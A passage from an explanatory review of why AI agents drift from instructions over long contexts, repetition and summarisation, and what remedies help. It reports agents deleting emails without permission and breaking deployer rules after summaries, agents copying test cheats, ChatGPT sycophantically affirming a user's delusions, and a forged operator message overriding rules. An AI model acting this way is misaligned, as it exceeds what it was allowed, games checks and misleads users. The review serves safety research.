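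Naming a favourite language doesn't necessarily break a rule. A second test came closer to measuring adherence by asking for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Four Anthropic models broke this instruction more often after the long coding session than after filler. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote far longer answers. The instruction was in the last message, so distance from it can't have been the cause. The newer models in the study often followed strict formats almost perfectly.

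But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that even filler and repeated harmless text weakened refusals in some older open models.

### How an inserted block breaks a count

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested whether relevant text does less damage than irrelevant text. Qwen3-8B processed 400 short records, one at a time, without reasoning first. For each record it gave the number of records so far, added two numbers, and checked whether the record's code had appeared before. Its own answers stayed in the context. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the count wrong.

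Serval then inserted a block of text before every record. In one condition, the block listed the codes that had already appeared, which was relevant to spotting duplicates. In another, the block was longer and contained irrelevant prose and made-up codes. The count went wrong in all 20 runs of each condition. Even a block that repeated the task's rules broke the count in six of eight runs.

The total length of the context can't have caused this damage. At step 100, the context was about 5,860 tokens long without a block, 6,250 with the relevant list and 6,670 with the irrelevant text. With the relevant list, the count typically first went wrong at step 18, when the context was much shorter than the error-free contexts at step 100. With the irrelevant text, which was longer, the first error typically came at step 114. The blocks also didn't accumulate, because Serval removed each one before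 the next step.

The shorter block's relevance doesn't seem to explain why it caused errors sooner. In a follow-up over 200 steps, Serval compared the relevant list with a list of irrelevant codes with the same layout and almost exactly the same length. The model's count went wrong in 19 of 20 runs with each list, typically by about step 18. The estimate was too imprecise to show that the lists were equally harmful, but Serval withdrew its earlier conclusion that the block's content was responsible. The layout may matter more, since the block separates the new record from the model's previous count.

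The count also depended on the model's earlier counts. When Serval raised one of them by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A rule such as "never email customers" doesn't require an agent to carry a number forward, so it may be less fragile.

The duplicate checks allow a rare comparison of the effects of context length and distance from the first copy of a code. When the first copy was 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so the longer context didn't make these duplicates harder to spot. The model missed 20 of 80 duplicates when the first copy was 150 steps back but only 8 of 80 when it was 300 steps back, so errors didn't rise steadily with distance. However, the model wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate once before step 200 and 39 times after it, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse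 with the new ones.

### A million words with one user

The longest conversation examined in this way took place in May 2025, when ChatGPT encouraged a user, Allan Brooks, to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words (Fortune, 2025). In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, using automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed Brooks's uniqueness.

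The Brooks case doesn't show whether weeks of repetition wore the model down, because there were other possible causes. Brooks repeated claims, but he also added new ones and reacted to what ChatGPT wrote, while the conversation grew longer and filled with the model's earlier agreement. The percentages are also totals for the whole conversation, so they don't show whether ChatGPT agreed more readily over time. If it agreed as readily on the first day as on the last, the cause would be the model's usual behaviour.

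By the end, the whole conversation also could not have fit in the model's context window, because a million words is more than even a 1-million-token window can hold.

Brooks came closest to making a comparison when he turned to Google's Gemini, which, according to Fortune, helped him break free of the delusion. Gemini hadn't been part of the conversation, but it was also a different model, so either difference could explain why it helped. Asking ChatGPT the same question in a new chat would have been a better comparison.

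OpenAI reported similar evidence from an agent in 2026. An internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and strengthened the model and its safeguards. The incident is a good reason to test models over long runs, but it doesn't show whether length, repetition or something else caused the behaviour.

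### An experiment that could separate the causes

The test case can be the order-processing agent, which has a rule against emailing customers. Each run ends with a temptation to break that rule, such as the missing parcel. Between the rule and the temptation, the agent reads 20,000 tokens of order records, and 25 of the records include a customer's note. Some of these notes contain a message from a single customer who wants the agent to send an email.

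The experimenter varies how many of the 25 notes carry the message (0, 1, 5 or 25) and what kind of message it is:

- **Exact copies:** the customer's message appears word for word each time, with a label showing that the software has resent it.
- **Paraphrases:** the customer makes the same point in different words.
- **New arguments:** the customer gives a different reason each time.
- **Unrelated text:** the customer repeats a message of equal length about something else, such as gift wrapping.

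The remaining notes are ordinary delivery instructions, all different. Every note has the same number of tokens, so the total length and the distance between the rule and the test stay fixed. A cold baseline puts the test directly after the rule. The condition with no copies is the same for all four kinds of message, so there are 14 conditions in total.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
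|---|---|
| Cold baseline and 0 copies | An effect of length and distance together |
| 0 and 1 exact copy | An effect of reading the message at all |
| 1 and 25 exact copies | An effect of repetition |
| 25 exact copies and 25 copies of the unrelated message | That the repeated text has to bear on the rule |
| 25 exact copies and 25 paraphrases | An effect of repeating the exact words |
| 25 paraphrases and 25 new arguments | An effect of additional reasons |

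If violations rose between the cold baseline and the condition with no copies of the message, then stayed level however many copies appeared, the cause would be length or distance. The experimenter could tell these apart by moving the records in front of the rule.

For a fair comparison, the experimenter should keep the last copy of the message in the same place in every condition, and use the same prewritten replies for the agent's earlier turns so that precedent doesn't vary. The message that is copied exactly should come from the same pool of 25 arguments as the new ones, and different runs should copy different arguments.

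### How many runs it would take

Suppose the agent breaks the rule in 10% of runs after one copy, and the experimenter wants to be able to detect a rise to 15% after 25. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where the *p* terms are the two violation rates. The *z* terms are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This gives

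$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

The runs are independent only if each uses a different situation. In practice, an experimenter would write a smaller number of situations, or items, and run each one several times. Some items will tempt the agent more than others, so ten runs of one item provide less information than single runs of ten items. If *m* is the number of runs per item and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item, the total has to grow by a factor of

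$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$$

for ten runs per item and a correlation of 0.3. The experiment then needs about 2,520 runs per condition, spread over 252 items. All 14 conditions would take about 35,000 runs for each model.

Running the same items more times can't make up for having too few items. With a correlation of 0.3, an experiment would need at least about 205 items per condition, however many times it ran each one. Using the same items in every condition would help, because much of the variation between items would cancel out. How much it helped would depend on whether repetition affected all the items similarly.

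The experimenter should also choose the main comparison in advance, preferably 1 exact copy against 25. With 12 independent comparisons at the 5% level, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had an effect.

Rare violations are much harder to study. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 independent runs per condition, so experiments need situations in which the agent is more likely to break its instructions. Existing experiments are far smaller. Serval's 20 runs per condition could reveal a count that failed every time, but not a change of five percentage points. Robinette and colleagues had 280 tests at each length. Even if all 280 had been independent, they could reliably have detected a rise from 10% only if it was at least about eight percentage points.

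## Which remedies carry over from people to models, and which do not?

Psychologists have tried several ways to protect people from repeated claims and escalating requests. Most involve telling people something, or asking them to do something, at the right moment. The equivalent for a model is adding text to its context. Engineers can also do things to a model that nobody can do to a person, such as deleting part of what it has read.

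### Warning about repetition

In *Unveiling the truth* (2017), Nadarevic and Aßfalg explained the illusory truth effect to some participants and asked them to avoid it. This made no significant difference in the first experiment. In the second, the researchers checked that participants had understood the warning and reminded them of it. The effect then shrank but didn't disappear.

Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020), in *Only half of what I'll tell you is true*, warned people that some of the claims they were about to read would be false. The warning reduced the effect of repetition but didn't eliminate it. Many laboratory studies routinely give such a warning, so they may underestimate how much repetition affects people who haven't been warned.

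In the nearest test on models, Metales and colleagues added a table showing that identical reports had one source. The table almost stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting the false claims but made little difference to phi4. Cheng and colleagues warned models that an earlier solution was wrong, but the warning didn't restore their accuracy. Most of Vaid's agents still copied a cheat after reading that an audit had rejected it.

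All of these warnings were about particular pieces of text. Nadarevic and Aßfalg warned people about repetition in general and left them to apply the warning themselves, which is harder. General advice to be careful with repeated claims probably wouldn't help a model like phi4 much, since it ignored an explicit statement that the reports had one source.

The position of a warning may also matter, because a standard language model processes each token using only the text before it. A warning before forty copies can change how the model processes every copy, while a warning after them can affect only the question and the answer. An experiment on models should try both positions.

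### Judging accuracy at first reading

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, asked some people to judge, on first reading, whether claims were true. Repetition had no effect on these people's later ratings of false claims if they knew the right answer, but it still affected their ratings of claims they knew nothing about. Ye and colleagues likewise found a much smaller effect of repetition among people who had judged truth the first time.

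For models, the closest evidence is an experiment in which Fastowski and Kasneci asked for the true answer rather than just an answer. Ten copies of a false sentence had lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, and this request recovered about two fifths of the loss, but it barely helped LLaMA-2-13B. The request came after the model had read all the copies, so the experiment tests whether focusing on accuracy helps, but not whether judging the sentence early does.

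An early judgement would have a further effect in a model because it would stay in the context. Suppose that when the order-processing agent first reads "an email would settle this", it has to write down whether the remark changes its rule. If it writes that the rule still applies, every later step has that note as a precedent, but a wrong answer would stay in the context too. The remedy therefore makes the first answer more important, and a deployer would want another check on it, such as having a member of staff read it.

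### Inoculation

In the early 1960s, William McGuire and his colleagues studied beliefs that Americans had rarely heard anyone question, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments supporting the belief, while others read weak arguments against it, together with refutations. When everyone later read a stronger attack, the second group kept more of their original belief even if the attack used arguments they hadn't seen before, an effect McGuire compared to vaccination.

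A deployer could try something similar by starting an agent's context with an invented exchange in which a user presses it to break a rule and it declines. Jordan describes an experiment in which researchers planted refusals this way, and attempts to obtain harmful answers then succeeded less often. In another study Jordan cites, the success rate of such attempts fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that opened with a refusal. The second result is only a correlation, since a request the model refuses at first may be one it would have kept refusing anyway.

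Planting refusals takes a few hundred tokens and requires no access to the model's weights. But the refusals may work only as precedents, which would make them different from McGuire's arguments. To test this, researchers could plant either a bare refusal or one that also answers the user's argument, then attack with a new argument and compare the results. Planted refusals could also make a model more compliant, since refusing an unrelated request made two of the models in Jordan's own experiment more willing to grant the next one.

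### Recognising the tactic

Friestad and Wright argued in 1994 that people learn how persuasion works and respond differently once they notice someone using a tactic on them. Jordan cites later work by Wong and Howard, who found that negotiators trusted the other side less when they detected a door-in-the-face request. The readers who suspected the microcredit founder of trying to persuade them also trusted him less.

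Meincke and colleagues found that reasoning models occasionally pointed out an attempt at persuasion, but this wasn't enough to cancel the overall effect of the persuasive prompts.

Jordan found no mention of any persuasion tactic in the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request. This counts against the idea that the technique backfired on several models because they saw through it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could notice a tactic without mentioning it. But noticing may not help much. In Tang and colleagues' test, the models that gave way to an insistent user often still had the correct position in their reasoning. A person who spots a trick usually has a motive to resist it, whereas a model may need an instruction about what to do next.

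### Waiting

In an experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the effect of repetition on truth ratings shrank over a month. Delay also weakens the door-in-the-face technique, which, according to the research Jordan reviews, depends on making the second request straight after the first. Delay does less to weaken the foot-in-the-door technique, since the first favour in Freedman and Fraser's study still had an effect two weeks later.

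Waiting has no effect on a model whose weights are fixed. If an agent stops at step 60 and resumes a month later with the same context, it assigns the same probabilities to its next action as it would have a second later. Adding more text after the earlier text does not reliably substitute for forgetting it. In the coding sessions Ding and colleagues studied, the change in the models' manner appeared early and declined only slightly over the rest of the session.

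### Asking the model to check itself

Sinha and colleagues tried to stop models from building on their own mistakes by telling them to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. The Gemma3 models, which reasoned step by step, became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply than without them.

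Self-checking hardly improved the reasoning versions of Qwen3. They had not been copying their earlier errors, so there was less to repair. They also made new arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. Sinha and colleagues conclude that self-checking is itself a long and error-prone task.

A rule against emailing customers is much easier to check than a sum of a hundred numbers, because the agent only has to look at its next action. Checking would also take few tokens. But the check takes place in the same context as everything else, so an agent that has come to treat a receipt as an exception to the rule could apply that exception in the check as well.

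### Restating the instruction

Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal at the fourth and seventh turns of conversations in which models played customers. This immediately reduced drift in most models, by up to 30% in Llama-3.1-8B, and another model scored the replies higher for keeping to the goal. Drift sometimes resumed in later turns. Two reminders add almost no overhead to a short conversation, but an agent might need dozens over a long run.

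Reminders can also interfere with the work. Qwen3-8B usually lost count when Serval repeated the task's rules before every record. A count is easier to disrupt than most rules, but the result is a reason to test a reminder on the actual task before adding it to every step.

A reminder can also improve performance without removing the influence it is meant to counter, as hints did for students in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*.

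Making the original instruction more explicit helps when the problem is ambiguity. Some agents in the investment simulation bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones, so Menon and colleagues tested agents with and without a statement in the system prompt that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. The agents had to continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. With the statement, GPT-5-mini consistently returned to its goal, which it had struggled to do without it. The other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse.

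Clarifying instructions takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only works for gaps the deployer can foresee. It also changes how some earlier measurements of drift should be interpreted, because part of what appeared to be weakening commitment was an agent following a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

### Starting again

A fresh session removes every repeated remark, earlier lapse and half-finished argument at once. In Vaid's experiment, most agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on the next problem, but fresh agents given only the earlier agents' notes cheated little more than usual.

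The obvious drawback of a new session is that the model loses whatever it needed from the old one. Huang and colleagues measured this with four models on real conversations from two public collections. They had GPT-5 judge whether replies were better when the model saw the full history or only the user's latest message. Deleting all the history clearly lowered quality, even though 36.4% of the later messages made sense by themselves.

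A less drastic option is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns. Sinha and colleagues tried this on Gemma3 12B in the running-total task, and the model stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. The task suits this remedy because the model needs only its last total and the next number. An order-processing agent may need the details of a promise it made to a supplier 80 steps ago, as well as the rule against emailing customers that it was given at the start, and a sliding window could drop both.

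### Deleting the model's own replies

Errors and habits in a model's earlier replies can spread to later ones, so another option is to delete those replies and keep the user's messages. Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder. Quality fell modestly in the main comparison, and the new replies stayed on topic about as often as before. When a user revealed mathematics problems piece by piece, deleting the earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy that models lose in this format.

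Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked better, often beating the full history with about an eighth of the text. It also made the new replies about 25% shorter, which may be part of why the judge preferred them, though brevity is an advantage in a chat.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the content of earlier replies was causing problems. They took 96 replies by GPT-5.2 that seemed to carry over a mistake or ignore a new request, replaced the replies that came before them with unrelated text of the same length, and had the model answer again. All 96 problems disappeared. Some would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, because the researchers had selected cases where something had gone wrong, but it is unlikely that all of them would have.

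Deletion also removes good precedents. In the test by Robinette and colleagues, Llama3 70B obeyed a rule more reliably when all its earlier replies had obeyed it. An agent with a clean record might therefore become less reliable if the software deleted that record. Agents also need to know what they have already done, so the practical approach is to replace the full history with a short log of actions. The log could record that order 61 went to the staff and leave out the three paragraphs the agent wrote about it.

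### When a summary drops the rule

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that when the software summarises a nearly full context, it removes 90–99% of the tokens. This could reduce repetition by shrinking forty copies of a remark to a single mention, but it can also remove the instruction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until the user told it to. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it, and the user then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

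The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the instruction (37%), but in only two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found almost the same split with seven other models. Each model received one of nine rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then did some unrelated work and received a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule with the full history in view. After the history was summarized once, models broke the rule in 30% of runs. For five models examined more closely, the rate was 38% when the summary had dropped the rule and 0% when it hadn't.

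GLM-5.1 always obeyed the rule in an unsummarised history of 5,900 tokens, so length wasn't responsible for the violations. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which agent used it. Three agents broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time with summaries by GLM-5.1, and 33% to 93% of the time with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

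When a model loses an instruction, it looks the same from the outside as when it becomes less likely to follow one it still has. If an agent started emailing customers at step 200, an observer could easily blame the forty remarks in its records when the real cause was a summary at step 150 that left out the instruction not to email them.

For two of the seven models, violations were more common after a summary than when Chen had never given the rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task look normal while leaving out the reason not to do it. With 27 runs per condition, the difference could be due to chance, but at least one summary in the inbox experiment similarly turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails.

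### Which rules disappear

Summaries preserve what an agent is building much better than how it is supposed to behave. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of real programming sessions dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of the product.

They also gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating, which stood in the first user message. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three, and by the tenth summary about two had gone. If every summary dropped each remaining rule with the same probability, the share still present after ten would be

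$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.02$$

or 2%, but about a third survived. A rule that makes it into the first summary therefore seems much safer afterwards. One reason may be that it then stands in a much shorter text. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept around 90% of instructions in some tests with 10,000-token histories, and far fewer with 100,000.

The risk is greatest for rules that only a deployer would think of, such as the company's rule against emailing customers. In Chen's experiment, summaries raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules that training already supports, such as not disclosing someone's personal data.

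Ordinary performance tests can miss the problem. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on tasks whether the software summarised the context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The agents could recover lost details by rereading their own files, but those files didn't contain the rules.

A sliding window can be worse than a summary because it automatically discards the oldest text. In Chen's comparison, keeping only recent text led to violations in 38% of runs, compared with 26% for ordinary summaries. Keeping both the beginning and the end led to no violations, because the rule was at the beginning.

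### Keeping the rule out of the summary

The simplest protection is to put the rule in a system prompt that the software never summarises. When Chen did this, summarising caused no additional violations, but when the same rule was in a user's message, violations rose by 50 points. Many agents get some of their rules from users or from documents they open while working, so this doesn't protect every rule.

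For those rules, Chen tested "pinning", in which the software stores each rule separately and adds it back word for word after every summary. Violations fell to zero in 189 runs across the seven models. A pinned rule took about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

Pinning still depends on the model treating the pinned text as authoritative. When a later message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules, violations rose to 17%. Adding a note that only the operator could change the rules reduced this to 10%. A model can't verify who wrote a message from its text alone, so Chen argues that operators need a separate channel for rule changes.

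Someone or something also has to identify the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which the software then attached to the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of instructions, while ordinary summaries kept 1% to 12% in the same three settings. With the list attached, the models chose the compliant option out of two in 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%, which is little better than guessing.

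The extra reading took at most about 13 seconds for a 100,000-token history. However, the small model read only the user's messages, so it would have missed a rule in a policy document that the agent opened with a tool.

Adding a rule back doesn't always stop an agent from breaking it. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after the summary, unauthorised deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. The agent then had both the rule and a summary that might describe deletion as the next step. This may be why the result is weaker than Chen's, though the models and tasks also differed.

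Users can make an instruction more likely to survive. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it helped to mark the instruction as important, state that it applied to the whole session, and place it late in the conversation. Repeating the instruction also helped, with little further gain after about 30 repetitions.

### Steering the model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can push its activations towards or away from a behaviour while it runs. Li and colleagues increased the attention that models paid to the system prompt, and the models followed it better. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for the effect of examples, which allows for such a push, suggests both what steering can achieve and where it stops. If *s* is the strength of the push, the number of examples at which the new behaviour becomes as likely as the old one is

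$$N^* = \left(\frac{-(b+s)}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With the invented values used earlier (*b* = −6, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.4), the crossover is at about 46 examples without any push and about 109 with a push of −4. That would make a large difference for an agent that will see 80 bad precedents, but it only postpones the change for one that will see 200. A stronger push would postpone it further, but pushing hard enough can damage a model's other abilities.

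The formula assumes that the push stays equally effective as the context grows, and the experiments behind it used personas rather than written rules. A company that uses a commercial model through an ordinary API usually can't steer the model's activations.

### Training on flawed histories

Nam and colleagues trained three small open models on multiple-choice questions whose context contained a wrong answer, either from the user or in the model's own earlier turns. The training rewarded only the right answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions without the planted wrong answers.

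When the model's earlier turns contained wrong answers to the test questions, accuracy was 43% higher, in relative terms, after training with planted errors than after ordinary training. The relative gain was 60% when the user suggested the wrong answer, which corresponds to a rise from about 33% of questions right to 52%, averaged over the models and the two subject areas.

This test is closer to repeated exposure than most, because the same wrong answer appeared in three earlier turns. With these mistakes in its context, Gemma 2 2B scored 22% on the reasoning questions before any training, 29% after ordinary training and 46% after training with planted errors. That training also helped on tests that hadn't been part of it.

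The results behind the average vary considerably. Ordinary training cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 72% to 14% on one test of resisting a user's wrong suggestion, so almost any alternative would have looked good by comparison. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the reasoning questions but about 20 points on questions about social situations. Several of Qwen2.5-3B's reported scores are identical for the two kinds of mistake, which looks like a copying error.

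The gains also did not reliably carry over to conversations in which the model had to recover from its own mistakes. Nam and colleagues point out that planted errors test whether a model can keep the ability it already has. A model that gets a question wrong by itself may not be able to solve it, and in that case ignoring the earlier answer won't supply the right one.

For instructions, this may be less of an obstacle. An agent that has emailed one customer can still refrain from emailing the next. A plausible next step is therefore to train the agent on histories that contain broken rules and reward it for following the rule anyway. This would take far more resources than a reminder, and only someone who can train the model could do it. The training would also need cases in which the earlier exception was legitimate, because an agent that ignored every precedent would also ignore a manager's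 permission.

In the table, a dash means that the remedy has no close human counterpart.

| Remedy | Effect in people | Effect in models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about repetition | Reduces the illusory truth effect but doesn't remove it | Naming the common source nearly eliminated the effect in one model and did almost nothing in another | Good in people, limited in models |
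| Judging accuracy first | Protects people who know the right answer | Asking for the truth at the end helped GPT-4o but hardly helped an older, smaller model | Good in people, indirect in models |
| Inoculation | Helps beliefs survive later attacks | Planted refusals reduced harmful answers, perhaps only as precedents | Good in people, indirect in models |
| Recognising the tactic | Lowers trust in the person using it | Models seldom name a tactic, and may comply even when they do | Moderate in people, weak in models |
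| Delay | Weakens some effects, but foot-in-the-door can last two weeks | None, because text in the context doesn't fade | Moderate in people, follows from the design of frozen models |
| Self-check prompts | – | Some early improvement, then faster exhaustion of the context | One arithmetic task |
| Restated instructions | Reminders of facts raise accuracy but leave the repetition effect unchanged | Reduce drift, sometimes only for a while, and can disrupt the task | Moderate, mostly from short conversations |
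| More explicit system prompt | Checking that people understood a warning may have made it work | Clear benefit for one model, little for the others | One simulation |
| Fresh session | – | Removes most of the influence of earlier text, along with useful history | Moderate |
| Sliding window | – | Reduces copied errors but can discard the rule | Good for the loss of rules, one task for the benefit |
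| Deleting the model's earlier replies | – | Removes carried-over errors at a modest cost in quality | Moderate for chat, weak for agents |
| Keeping rules outside the summary | – | Prevents most or all violations caused by lost rules | Good, from two separate studies |
| Steering activations | – | Strengthens adherence, but enough examples may still outweigh it | Limited, from older or small models |
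| Training on planted errors | Resembles inoculation | Large average gains that vary by model and subject | Moderate for wrong answers, none yet for broken instructions |
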